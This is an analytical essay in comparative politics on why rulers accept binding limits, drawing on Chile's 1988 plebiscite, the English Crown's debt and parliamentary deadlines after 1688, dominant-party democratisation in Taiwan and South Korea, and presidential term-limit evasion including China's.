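The other three commanders held most of the power to enforce the date. They could veto any lawful extension, and they had forces that Pinochet did not command. The navy and air force probably could not have beaten the army in a war, but they did not need to, because many army officers might have refused to fight other Chilean servicemen to overturn a vote held under Pinochet's own constitution.

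The voters and the Tribunal mattered because they changed what the commanders would have had to do to help Pinochet. Without a reliable count, the commanders could have accepted a claim of victory and said they believed it. Once Matthei had spoken to the press and Jarpa had conceded, they would have had to join him in openly breaking the rules. This is close to Weingast's argument, except that three members of the government were among those who needed a common signal.

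The case also supports Boix and Svolik's condition. Leigh had a veto in 1978, but it did not save him because the other two commanders sided with Pinochet. Ten years later, under the same unanimity rule, Pinochet stood alone. The outcome on both occasions depended on which commanders were willing to act together.

The commanders gave up little by enforcing it. The constitution kept their services largely free from civilian control and gave them a say in appointing some senators. A 1978 amnesty still covered most of the crimes the regime had committed in its first years, and Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until 1998. The other commanders could let the presidency go because they expected to be safe without it. Pinochet might have found them more willing to sign if losing the vote had meant prison for all four.

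## Whether the settlement of 1688 made the Crown's promises credible

Pinochet left office on a fixed date because the other commanders would not help him extend his term. English kings after 1688 also faced deadlines, since much of their income expired unless Parliament renewed it. North and Weingast gave more weight to Parliament's veto over changes to loan terms than to these deadlines, and took rising government debt and falling interest rates as signs that lenders trusted the Crown more. Scholars have since disputed whether lenders did, how much the law had changed, and whether the veto, party politics or the deadlines mattered most.

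### Interest rates on both sides of 1688

People who fear that a king will seize their property invest only if they expect a high return. The economic historian Gregory Clark reasoned in 1996 that returns should therefore have fallen if the Revolution made property safer. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, explains that Clark studied what charities earned on land, houses, tithes and private bonds between 1540 and 1837 and found no fall after 1688. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, adds that neither the Civil War nor the Revolution disturbed returns on English farmland, whereas rents in the Dutch province of Zeeland did fluctuate in wartime. The fluctuations in Zeeland show that rents could respond to danger where it existed.

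Clark's evidence counts heavily against the idea that the Stuarts threatened property in general. Cox replies that a greedy king would probably have taken from charities last. Kings had more influence over rights that they sold themselves, such as the right to build a toll road or make a river navigable, because they could later sell a competing right to someone else. After the Revolution, only Parliament could grant such rights. Cox cites Dan Bogart's finding that investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years up to 1688.

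*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) tracks the government's borrowing costs from 1690 to 1790, measured as the interest it paid divided by the debt it owed. Rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability, and they moved with Dutch rates. Long-term debt cost 13.5 per cent in 1694 and 8.5 per cent in 1699, and England did not borrow as cheaply as the best continental borrowers until about 1730. Debt per person stayed below the Dutch level until around 1780. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

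This kind of average can lag behind what new lenders think. If a government owes £10 million at 8 per cent and borrows another £1 million at 4 per cent, its average cost falls only to about 7.6 per cent. But new loans were expensive in the 1690s too, so the lag cannot explain the whole delay.

The account books of the Corporation of London, which governed the City, show that it could borrow cheaply before the Revolution. Between 1638 and 1683 the Corporation borrowed almost £920,000 in 2,184 loans from 1,203 people. Its average interest rate, weighted by loan size, fell from about 7.5 per cent in 1640 to 4 per cent by 1681, when it matched the rate in Holland. When one of the two rates changed, the other tended to change by roughly the same amount. A more active market in the Corporation's bonds closed about one percentage point of the gap between them. The national government did not borrow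 at 4 per cent until the 1720s, so its low eighteenth-century rates may owe much to a European trend that began under the Stuarts.

However, the Corporation and the Crown were separate borrowers. In the 1670s Londoners lent to the Corporation at 6 per cent or less with no security but its reputation, while Charles II was in default to his own creditors. This fits North and Weingast's view that lenders had a particular reason to distrust the king. The series also shows that a low rate can be a poor measure of safety, because the Corporation defaulted in 1683, two years after borrowing at 4 per cent.

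### How much people would lend

Since a larger debt is more tempting to repudiate, a lender who distrusts a king may lend him less, or for a shorter time, instead of charging more interest. Economists call this credit rationing. If lenders behave this way, growing trust will mainly increase the amount they lend.

Cox therefore looks at the amount of debt, separating long-term from short-term loans. From 1600 to 1693 the Crown had no funded long-term debt, meaning debt with a tax set aside to pay it. It owed £1.2 million of such debt in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. Short-term debt, which had stood at about £1 million since the 1630s, grew roughly fivefold by 1695. Before the Revolution no one would voluntarily make the Crown a long-term loan, so there are no earlier long-term interest rates to compare with later ones.

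These amounts reflect more than trust. William III had a war to pay for, so he wanted to borrow more than his predecessors, and heavier taxes let him repay more. But tax receipts had only tripled by 1700, while total debt had grown more than fifteenfold by 1697. Lenders were advancing far more against each pound of revenue than before.

If lenders trusted Parliament, it is odd that they charged so much in the 1690s. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a later book chapter by Cox, offers an explanation. Let *q* be the chance that the government will be unable to change the terms of a loan by itself. Let *C* be what lenders expect to receive if it cannot, and *M* what they expect if it can. The loan is then worth

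*qC* + (1 − *q*)*M*.

Suppose a king promises to pay £100 from an ample tax. Lenders think there is a 75% chance that he will be unable to change the terms, and they expect to receive only £60 if he can. His promise is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60, or £90. Now suppose Parliament takes away his power to change the terms, but the debt must be paid from a tax that will bring in only £90. The promise is still worth £90.

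Cox argues that Parliament would not grant long-term taxes until it controlled how the Crown spent them, so much of the early debt had too little revenue behind it or ranked behind other claims. The government reliably paid the well-funded debts, but the others twice built up into a crisis within 25 years. This explains how interest rates could stay high even though the law protected lenders better than before, though lenders who lost money when a tax fell short may not have cared that nobody had broken the law.

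### Old rules that kings began to obey

North and Weingast treated the settlement as a new set of rules. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that it transformed English government but find little in it that was new.

| Limit on the Crown | Precedent before 1688 |
|---|---|
| Parliament should meet often | A statute under Edward III called for a parliament every year |
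| Parliament could examine royal spending | It had done so under an act of 1624 and through bodies set up in 1644 and 1667 |
| The king could not use special courts such as the Star Chamber | Parliament abolished them in 1641 |
| A king who abused his power might lose his throne | Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 |

The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments "ought to be held frequently". Yet Parliament met every year from 1689, and its sessions lasted 112 days on average, almost twice as long as before. Pincus and Robinson conclude that the main change was in practical power, because Parliament could now enforce rules that earlier kings had evaded.

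Some of William's concessions support them. In 1689 he let Parliament abolish the Hearth Tax, a tax on fireplaces that had brought James II £200,000 a year, more than a tenth of his income. That year a judge also ruled that only Parliament could create overseas trading monopolies. Earlier Stuarts had dismissed judges for less, but William took no action against this one. No clause of the settlement required either concession.

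Pincus and Robinson reject two simple explanations for this. The first is that Parliament kept the king poor. They reply that William was short of money partly because he had given up the Hearth Tax. That reply is weaker than it looks, since a king who needs Parliament's goodwill may have to give up one tax to get others. The second explanation is that war forced William to bargain. They reply that Louis XIV of France fought the same wars without ceding much authority, which is better evidence that war alone does not limit a king's power. A king at war needs to bargain only if he cannot raise the money some other way.

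James II wanted to reorganise England's colonies in America and, with the head of the East India Company, build a territorial empire in India. He expected the empire to give him a large income with little oversight from Parliament. The Revolution ended this plan. If the plan had succeeded, James would have had less reason to listen to Parliament, even if he had kept every promise to summon it.

### Lenders with a party behind them

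William wanted above all to contain Louis XIV, and Pincus and Robinson argue that only the Whigs would pay for the land war this required. The Whigs represented merchants and manufacturers who feared French control of trade. Many Tories represented landowners, who paid much of the tax, and preferred a cheaper war at sea. William sympathised with the Tories on most other issues, but he needed Whig money. The Whigs founded the Bank of England against strong Tory opposition, and in 1696 leading Tories tried to replace it with a bank of their own.

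The political scientist David Stasavage also ties the Crown's credit to the Whigs. His *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007) presents statistical evidence that credibility depended more directly on which party was in power than on institutions. He thinks the Revolution may have started the change in public finance, but that the change became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of control.

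A parliamentary veto protects lenders only if someone in Parliament wants to use it. Most voters and members were not lenders, and landowners might have welcomed a default that cut their taxes. Stasavage explains that government creditors belonged to a larger Whig coalition, which took common positions on religion and foreign policy as well as finance. Party leaders could get their members to vote together, so a member who joined the Whigs because he feared a Catholic king would also vote to protect the Bank's shareholders. In his book, Stasavage suggests that English-style institutions would probably not have made French promises more credible, because the balance of parties was different in France.

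Credibility with lenders is less admirable than North and Weingast's account suggests. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) reviews seven centuries of European borrowing and compares two explanations for why states borrowed well. The first is that they had shared government, monitoring and openness. The second is that their creditors had privileged access to decisions, while the people who paid the taxes had little say. The evidence favours the second. Such a state keeps its promises to lenders because lenders help to run it, and it may treat everyone else badly.

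Party control was also a fragile safeguard, because an election could end it. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis. Pincus and Robinson use the episode against North and Weingast's claim that the Revolution made government more predictable. It also supports Stasavage's argument, because the lenders reacted to a change of ministers under the same constitution. But the financiers may have wanted to hurt their opponents as well as protect their money, so their refusal does not show exactly how likely they thought a default was.

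If borrowing became easier from 1715, peace could explain it just as well as Whig control could, because Britain had ended more than a decade of war with France in 1713.

### Income with an expiry date

Cox accepts that many of the settlement's rules were old, but he thinks North and Weingast, like their critics, missed an important new one. The Bill of Rights of 1689, which put the Declaration into law, made it illegal for the Crown to levy money "for longer time" than Parliament had granted. Parliament then began to grant money for short periods. It had given Charles II and James II the customs for life, but it gave them to William in two six-month grants, followed by grants of one, four and five years. The customs made up more than a fifth of his income, and he would lose them each time a grant expired unless he reached a new agreement with Parliament.

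Cox measures how much of a king's income Parliament could threaten in this way. Let *T* be the yearly income that will end unless Parliament renews it, *P* the permanent yearly income, and *n* the number of years before *T* can end. A loss far in the future worries a king less than one next year, so Cox discounts it at a yearly rate *r*, which he sets at 10 per cent. The threat, as a share of the king's income, is then

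*T*(1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ/(*P* + *T*).

William and Mary had an average income of £2,897,777 a year between November 1688 and September 1691. Cox counts £691,836 of this as permanent, which leaves £2,205,941 that could end. He assumes that it could end after one year, so the share is

(2,205,941/1.1)/2,897,777 = 0.69, or 69 per cent.

James II had an income of about £1.9 million, most of it for life. Parliament had limited his extra duties on wine, vinegar, tobacco and sugar to eight years, and those on linens and silks to five. By the same method, the threat to end these duties came to only about 7 per cent of his income.

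Part of this tenfold difference comes from discounting. The formula counts a pound that will disappear in eight years as 47 pence, and one that will disappear next year as 91. Without discounting, the share of income that Parliament could end is 76 per cent for William and 11 to 15 per cent for James, still a five- to sevenfold difference. Cox's other assumptions, if anything, understate how much of William's income was at risk. William had almost no settled income in his first two years, and his first customs grants lasted only six months.

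Expiry dates changed what happened when the king and Parliament failed to agree. James kept nearly all his income and could send the members home, whereas William would lose most of his income. Parliament could therefore punish William by doing nothing, without having to pass anything or overcome his veto.

Shorter grants also made Parliament more willing to grant taxes. When members granted a tax for a year rather than for life, they did not have to trust the king for the rest of his reign, because they could refuse to renew it if he misused the money. They also began to state in the law what each tax was for and to check how the Crown had spent the money. Such checks had been of little use when Parliament could not act on what it found.

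Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and declined slowly over that period. By 1695 they had more than doubled from that average, and by 1700 they had tripled. War accounts for some of this increase, but it does not fully explain Cox's evidence on borrowing. He added up the loans that Parliament authorised in the laws granting money to the Crown.

| Period | Loans authorised per year, as a share of royal income |
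|---|---|
| Charles II, 1672–84 | 5.1% |
| James II, 1685–88 | 5.3% |
| William and Mary, 1688–90 | 74.8% |
| William III, 1699–1700 | 46.4% |

Even in 1699 and 1700, when England was at peace, Parliament authorised loans on about nine times the scale it had under James. It had authorised few during Charles II's war against the Dutch. Cox infers that Parliament had gained a veto over new debt. Without this veto, a king could have borrowed to replace taxes Parliament withheld, or borrowed first and then asked Parliament to choose between repaying the debt and defaulting. William resisted the veto until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and another customs deadline was approaching.

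### Why the deadlines held

A time limit on a grant of taxes did not by itself stop a king from collecting them. In 1625 the House of Commons offered Charles I the main customs duties for one year instead of for life. The bill never became law, and he collected the duties anyway. James II also began to collect the customs in 1685 before Parliament had granted them, and Parliament then gave him most of them for life. The 1689 clause made this plainly illegal, but Charles I had ignored other clear laws.

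William's position was different because he needed new taxes. Merchants might go on paying a familiar duty at the port, but he also needed loans secured on taxes that did not yet exist. The deadline set the time for bargaining, and the king's need for more money gave Parliament leverage. This supports Pincus and Robinson's emphasis on practical power.

The threat to stop the money was also clumsy. Cox points out that cutting off funds with troops in the field could have lost the war, which many members wanted to win as much as William did. Parliament found a less risky way to punish the king, through his ministers. It came to hold them responsible for whatever he did on their advice, and it could refuse money until he dismissed them. William could give up a minister more easily than a war, so Parliament seldom had to cut off funds.

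### Soldiers and parliaments by the calendar

Parliament also made the king's control of the army depend on its regular consent. The Bill of Rights forbade him to keep a standing army in peacetime without that consent. The Mutiny Act of 1689 allowed military courts to punish soldiers for mutiny and desertion, which the ordinary law did not permit in peacetime. The first act lasted only about seven months, and Parliament usually renewed it for a year at a time. Without it, officers would have had no clear legal power to keep their men in the ranks. Money for the armed forces came to depend on a yearly vote too, and the authority to spend it lapsed without a new budget.

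Neither rule could physically stop a king who had the army's loyalty. Cox argues that the rules were still valuable because a king who meant to crush Parliament would have to break the law early, while he was still gathering or keeping his forces, which would give his opponents more time to organise. This is close to Weingast's argument about clear lines.

The best test came after William's first war with France ended in 1697. His army and navy had averaged more than 115,000 men during the war, and he wanted to keep a large army because he expected to fight Louis again. Parliament voted to keep only 7,000 soldiers in England and made him send home his Dutch Guards. He was angry enough to draft a speech giving up the throne, but he complied. Parliament's control over the soldiers' pay mattered more than the Mutiny Act, which did not force him to comply, since Parliament had let it lapse in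 1698 and the remaining soldiers stayed in service.

William at first had more success resisting a limit on how long he could keep a parliament. A king who found a friendly House of Commons had reason to avoid elections, and Charles II had kept one parliament for almost eighteen years. In 1693 both houses passed a bill requiring more frequent elections, and William vetoed it. In December 1694 he accepted the Triennial Act, which required a parliament to meet at least once every three years and limited each parliament to three years. His four-year customs grant was about to run out, and Parliament renewed it for five years in the same session. The timing suggests a bargain, though he also needed money for the war and may have given way for that reason alone.

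The Triennial Act of 1694 divided Whigs and Tories as well as Parliament and the king. Pincus and Robinson show that its main sponsors were Tories, who expected members facing frequent elections to vote against new taxes. The Whigs wanted Parliament to sit often but wanted less frequent elections. In 1716, with a secure majority, they passed the Septennial Act, which extended the maximum life of a parliament from three years to seven, including the one then sitting. The three-year limit had lasted 22 years, and the members it bound were able to change it by passing an ordinary law.

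### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The accounts differ on who would get better terms, and when. If European markets and war drove the cost of borrowing, the gap between English and Dutch rates should depend mainly on war and invasion scares, whichever party governed. If Whig control mattered most, the gap should widen when the Tories gained power and narrow when they lost it, with war and peace held constant. A fair comparison would use loans of the same length backed by equally good taxes, because an underfunded loan would be expensive on any of these accounts.

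We can learn more from Cox's account about political concessions than about interest rates. If Parliament's power came from the expiry dates on tax grants, kings should have conceded most just before those grants expired. William's concessions of 1693 and 1694 fit this pattern, but he also made both during an expensive war. Peacetime deadlines would be better evidence, as would cases in which a king had enough permanent income to ignore a deadline. It would also help to know whether ministers expected taxpayers to refuse payment once a grant had expired. If letters showed that they did, that expectation would explain why William respected deadlines when Charles I had not.

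Many European states later copied the English rule that Parliament must approve the budget, but only some made the government's authority to spend lapse if parliament refused. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* reports that revenue grew in all of these countries, but substantially more where spending authority lapsed. This finding favours Cox over an account based only on English parties. It does not rule out practical power as the underlying cause, because a parliament strong enough to insist on such a rule may also have been strong enough to control spending without it. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) similarly traces the English settlement to the rise of landowners who lived from commercial farming and did not depend on royal favour.

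A better comparison would be countries that adopted the rule for an accidental reason, such as copying a neighbour's constitution. If their governments also became more trustworthy, the expiry date would explain much of the improvement. If a strong executive kept spending after the date passed, as Charles I had kept collecting customs, the date would matter only where someone could already make the ruler respect it.

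## Whether ruling parties choose limits, and whether the limits last

William III accepted deadlines because he needed taxes that only Parliament could grant. Many twentieth-century ruling parties were stronger, with obedient parliaments and police who could jail anyone who objected, yet some still agreed to elections they might lose. Political scientists disagree about whether these parties took this risk deliberately or by mistake. They also don't know how long such limits last, since a rule that doesn't hinder a ruler in one decade may hinder him in the next.

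### Conceding while still strong

Slater and Wong (2013), in *The Strength to Concede*, argue that some authoritarian parties accepted free elections because they expected to win them. Such a party gives up certain victory, but it can compete for votes and will probably stay in power, whereas military officers have to leave office when they restore democracy.

In an earlier essay, Slater and Wong (2012) describe when this is likely. The party must be much stronger than its opponents, usually because it has long run a capable state that made the country richer. It must also see a clear sign that its power has begun to decline, such as a bad election result, an economic crisis, protests against its right to rule, or a threat from a foreign patron to withdraw support. Finally, its top leaders must decide that reform is the better way to keep power. Slater and Wong call the period just after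 the party's power peaks the "bittersweet spot".

An example shows why a party might concede only then. Suppose it values the next term in office at 100, or at 110 if it wins a fair election, because fewer people will question its right to govern. Losing a fair election is worth 20 while the party is still respected, since it can recover in opposition. Near collapse, losing is worth −60, because the winners will want revenge. Being overthrown after refusing to reform is worth −100.

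| Position of the party | Chance of winning a fair election | Risk of overthrow without reform | Value of conceding | Value of holding on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 85% | 1% | 96.5 | 98 |
| After a warning | 80% | 10% | 92 | 80 |
| Near collapse | 20% | 35% | −26 | 30 |

A ruling party at its peak has nothing to gain from reform. Near collapse, it fights on because it cannot risk losing, as Slater and Wong thought the rulers of Syria and Zimbabwe were doing in 2012. Between these two points, it does better by conceding reform as long as its chance of winning is above two thirds.

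### Taiwan under the Kuomintang

The Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, lost the Chinese civil war and moved its government to Taiwan in 1949. It ruled the island under martial law for 38 years. Members of the national parliament elected on the mainland in 1947 and 1948 kept their seats for decades because the government could not hold new elections there. In 1960 the National Assembly, which chose the president, suspended the constitution's two-term limit so that Chiang Kai-shek could stay. He died in office in 1975, and his son Chiang Ching-kuo became president three years later.

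The younger Chiang led a party with a record of rapid economic growth, but signs of trouble were growing. Taiwan had lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979. That December the police broke up a rally in Kaohsiung, and the government jailed the organisers. To contain the backlash, Chiang let opposition candidates compete in elections in 1980 and 1983.

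In September 1986 the opposition founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), although the law banned new parties. Chiang did not arrest its leaders. The government announced plans to end martial law and legalise new parties, and in December it held elections for some of the seats in parliament. According to Taiwan Today, DPP candidates campaigned openly under their party's name, but the ballot papers did not show it. They won 12 of the 73 legislative seats that voters could fill.

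Chiang had not yet risked much. Most members of parliament still held their old mainland seats, so the KMT would have kept its majority however people voted. He lifted martial law in July 1987 and died the following January.

*Ethnic politics and democratic transition in Taiwan* separates this period of liberalisation, from 1987 to 1990, from the democratisation of 1991 to 1996. The KMT took its main risk in the later period, under Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui. After large student protests in 1990, the constitutional court ruled that the mainland-era members had to leave by the end of 1991. Voters then elected the whole National Assembly, and the KMT won about 71 per cent of the vote. It won 53 per cent in the 1992 legislative election, and Lee won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54 per cent.

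In Taiwan's 2000 presidential election, a popular former KMT politician ran as an independent and split the party's vote. The DPP's Chen Shui-bian won with 39 per cent, and the KMT handed over power. The KMT regained the presidency in 2008, and its president left office in 2016 when he reached the two-term limit.

Taiwan is the best case for Slater and Wong's argument, since the KMT was strong and its gamble succeeded. But the KMT bound itself through a series of steps rather than a single decision. Most of the steps looked safe at the time, and they were often responses to its opponents. The opposition DPP formed before it was legal, and the number of protests rose from 175 in 1983 to 1,172 in 1988. Each step also made the next harder to refuse. Once voters had elected a whole parliament, the party could not have gone back to appointing one without a crackdown that might have lost it American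 support.

### South Korea, and parties that held on

In South Korea the pressure built faster. In June 1987 President Chun Doo-hwan, a former general, had the ruling party nominate his friend Roh Tae-woo to succeed him, under an indirect election system that favoured the government. Huge protests followed, and office workers joined the students. On 29 June Roh accepted direct elections. He won in December with less than 37 per cent of the vote, because the two main opposition leaders ran against each other.

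The ruling party merged with one of these rivals in 1990 and won the next presidential election too. In *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia*, Denney (2013) thought that authoritarian politics lingered in South Korea a quarter century later. The old regime's leaders, Chun and Roh, did less well than their party. In 1996 a court convicted both for their parts in the 1979 coup and the killing of protesters in 1980.

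In 2011, Singapore's People's Action Party had its worst election result since independence, with 60 per cent of the vote. Slater and Wong thought this put it in the ideal position to concede democratic reforms. The party instead changed some unpopular policies and kept its hold on the electoral system. In 2025 it won about 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats.

The Chinese Communist Party does not face competitive national elections, so it has no results from which to judge whether it is declining or whether it could win. Slater and Wong suggested that the party might be more likely to reform from increased strength than from extreme weakness. The party has since grown much stronger but has moved away from reform.

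Their third candidate for reform was Malaysia's ruling party, UMNO, which they thought had missed its best chance in 1998. UMNO lost power in 2018 without making comparable concessions, and the prime minister who led it to that defeat went to prison for corruption in 2022.

Slater and Wong named these parties in advance, so they offer a fairer test than Taiwan. None chose to concede. Slater and Wong's later book, *From Development to Democracy* (2022), treats authoritarian strength as necessary but not sufficient, and adds that leaders must be confident of stability as well as victory. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever a strong party holds on to power, one can say its leaders lacked confidence.

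### Democracy by mistake

Slater and Wong studied a handful of Asian parties. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every move towards democracy between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions. Some definitions require a large rise on a scale of democracy, others require a country to cross a threshold such as competitive elections, and the rest require both. This gave 316 episodes, of which Treisman dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform in them. One was Chile in 1909, which had qualified only because more men had learned to read and so could vote, according to the paper's online appendix.

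Treisman summarized each of the remaining 270 episodes using histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources. He then judged how likely it was that the rulers had made any of ten kinds of mistake that helped bring about democracy.

| Path to democracy | Average share of cases | Range across the eight definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate: the rulers were still in office when they announced reform and had made no clear mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
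| Unavoidable: the rulers fell before any reform and had made no clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| By mistake: at least one error probably contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

The mistakes vary. France's King Louis-Philippe refused even mild electoral reform and lost his throne in 1848. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he thought Britain would not fight. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions to strengthen the Soviet system and could not control the results. Others, such as Pinochet in Chile, called votes they wrongly expected to win.

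Treisman also tested five theories in which rulers share power because it is useful to them. On average, 29 per cent of all cases probably fit at least one of these theories, but in most of those cases a mistake had come first. Only about a third of the deliberate cases fit any of the five, and in the rest the rulers had acted for other reasons, such as foreign occupation. One of the five, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of reform under threat of revolt, fits about 5 per cent of all cases, although popular unrest came before at least three quarters of all cases. In *Democracy by Mistake*, an essay for general readers in Asterisk, Treisman says he found plausible cases for each rationale, but not many.

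Treisman does not count it as a mistake when a ruler democratises because he expects to dominate afterwards. But he reads Slater and Wong's cases differently from them. He puts Lee Teng-hui of Taiwan and B. J. Habibie of Indonesia among leaders who undermined a regime that had trusted them to preserve it. KMT veterans were so angry with Lee that they expelled him from the party after he left office. Treisman thinks South Korea probably fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

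These readings conflict partly because they concern different people. Lee may have chosen democracy deliberately, while the colleagues who had promoted him made a mistake. A dominant party may therefore end up bound because it misjudged its leader rather than because it chose to limit itself.

### How hindsight could mislead both sides

Treisman defines a mistake by the actual odds, regardless of what the ruler believed at the time. In the example above, a party that has had a warning should concede only if its chance of winning is above two thirds. Conceding is therefore a sound decision if the true chance is 80 per cent and a mistake if it is 50 per cent. Historians cannot observe the true chance. They know who won, and may too readily assume that a winner had good odds and a loser had bad ones.

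Slater and Wong risk judging a party's decision to concede by its result, as the case of Nicaragua's Sandinistas shows. In 1990 surveys gave President Daniel Ortega such a large lead that he was calmly writing his acceptance speech when the polls closed. He lost, and Treisman lists the election among the mistakes. If he had won, the Sandinistas might now look like a party that conceded from strength. Slater and Wong write of their Asian parties that "history has shown that they chose wisely", but a good result does not show that the decision was good or that the leaders were confident when they made it. Indonesia's Golkar came second in the 1999 election with 22 per cent of the vote, but Slater and Wong count it as thriving because it joined every coalition government in the years that followed.

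Treisman's account has a different weakness. He studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so he cannot say how often dictators make similar mistakes and survive. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 crises end in democracy, and mistakes came before 74 of these. If a historian looking equally hard would find mistakes in 270 of the 900 crises that dictators survived, democracy followed about 22 per cent of the crises with mistakes and 4 per cent of those without. If the historian would find mistakes in 630 of the 900, the figures are 10.5 and 8.8 per cent, and the mistakes made little difference.

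Treisman counted an error only if the ruler had a feasible alternative, and he rejected about 7 per cent of apparent mistakes because avoiding them would have required changing too much else in history. A research assistant who had not seen his conclusions coded 14 of the cases and also found mistakes in 12 of them. Most rulers who made one mistake made several, so removing a doubtful one seldom changes the result. These checks show that his judgments are consistent, but they do not remove the influence of hindsight, because the assistant read the same sources, many of whose writers already knew that the ruler had fallen.

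Party leaders' records from before the vote, such as private polls and minutes of meetings, would be better evidence. Researchers could also give historians accounts of decisions with the outcomes removed, including decisions by rulers who survived.

Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) quotes the political scientist Michael Miller, who argues that democratisation is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible. This can happen because leaders are already weak or because they expect to stay strong afterwards. Many cases of both kinds fit his argument. It also implies that a party conceding from strength does not expect the new rule to constrain it. The rule limits the party only if it later loses and someone can make it leave office.

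### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits give the clearest evidence on whether limits last, because everyone knows when a president is due to leave. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Uganda's parliament repealed the two-term limit in 2005 and the age limit for presidents in 2017 (Grothe and Vaughan 2026, *Overstaying Their Welcome*), and Museveni was still president at 81.

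In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues made the first global survey that included failed attempts to stay in office. They found 234 occasions from 2000 onwards, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to expire, and counted 60 attempts to get round the limit. They estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, and that outside the strongest democracies about half did.

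| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

No president in the survey simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues argue that this is because the rule is clear, so presidents change it before they would have to break it.

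Amendments failed more often than most other methods, usually because of popular resistance. A proposed amendment gives opponents something definite to organise against, whereas a court ruling may arrive with little warning. But presidents choose their method, and those who go to the courts have often already filled them with allies, so the high success rate of court rulings may reflect the president's power more than the method.

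Courts themselves seldom stopped anyone. They helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts, and only Colombia's Constitutional Court clearly halted one.

Newer counts suggest that evasion remains common, although they measure different things. Grothe and Vaughan of Freedom House found in July 2026 that sitting heads of state in at least 36 countries had changed term limits or benefited from changes. More than 85 per cent of the presidents seeking to extend their rule governed countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) counted 30 of 54 African countries without working term limits. Of these, 14 had leaders who had evaded the limit, eight had suffered military coups, and eight had no limit to begin with.

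A limit may last longer if it restricts the ruler less. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be autocrats are more likely to obey a rule that lets them return after a break, and that their absence gives rivals time to grow stronger. Vladimir Putin obeyed such a rule in 2008, when he became prime minister and an ally took the presidency. He returned to the presidency in 2012, and in 2020 he had the constitution changed so that his earlier terms did not count. Putin's rivals gained little from his absence because he kept control of the government.

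### China's two terms

Mao Zedong led China until his death in 1976, and officials who had suffered under him wanted to prevent another ruler like him. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping, the new dominant leader, criticised the concentration of power and the custom of holding office for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms.

The presidential term limit constrained China's leader less than it seemed to, because the presidency is largely ceremonial. His power comes from his posts as general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the commission that controls the army, neither of which had a term limit. Deng never held the presidency, and he helped remove two general secretaries while formally ranking below them.

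For the top party posts, leaders relied on informal retirement norms. In 1997 Jiang Zemin used an age limit of 70 to make a rival, Qiao Shi, retire, although Jiang was 71 and stayed in office. From 2002 members of the party's highest committee retired if they were 68 or older when a party congress met. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept command of the army until 2004. His successor, Hu Jintao, handed over both posts in 2012 and the presidency a few months later.

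These norms had some value for the party elite. Versteeg and colleagues cite research finding that term limits can make an authoritarian regime more stable, because ambitious politicians who expect a turn in office have less reason to plot. But nobody outside the elite could enforce the norms, and inside the elite the norms had depended on a balance between Deng's generation of elders and rival groups of officials.

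By 2018 Xi Jinping had upset that balance. His campaign against corruption had removed powerful rivals, including senior generals, and he had not promoted an obvious successor. In late February the party published constitutional amendments, including one that removed the limit on presidential terms. Two weeks later the legislature approved them by 2,958 votes to two. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023. Some officials older than 68 also kept senior posts, while younger ones retired.

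Xi could have given up the presidency and kept the posts that mattered. He changed the constitution instead, which supports the view that a clear rule is awkward to leave in place. The rule also made him reveal his plans five years before his second term ended. In England, such an early warning could help Parliament organise against a king, but nobody in China was able to use it.

### A court for investors in Egypt

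Egypt's rulers set up a constitutional court for much the reason North and Weingast would expect. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had nationalised large parts of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s. His successor, Anwar Sadat, invited private investors back in 1974, but they were slow to come because a government that had seized property could do so again. In 1979 Sadat's government created the Supreme Constitutional Court, which could strike down laws and had a large say in choosing its own members. The political scientist Tamir Moustafa argues that the regime wanted above all to convince investors that their property was safe.

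The court protected property and helped former owners claim compensation for what Nasser had taken. It also went further than the government had wanted. Challenges to the electoral laws led to early parliamentary elections in 1987 and 1990. In 2000 the court ruled that judges had to supervise every polling station. In that year's election the ruling party's official candidates won fewer than 40 per cent of the seats, and the party recovered its majority only when independents joined it.

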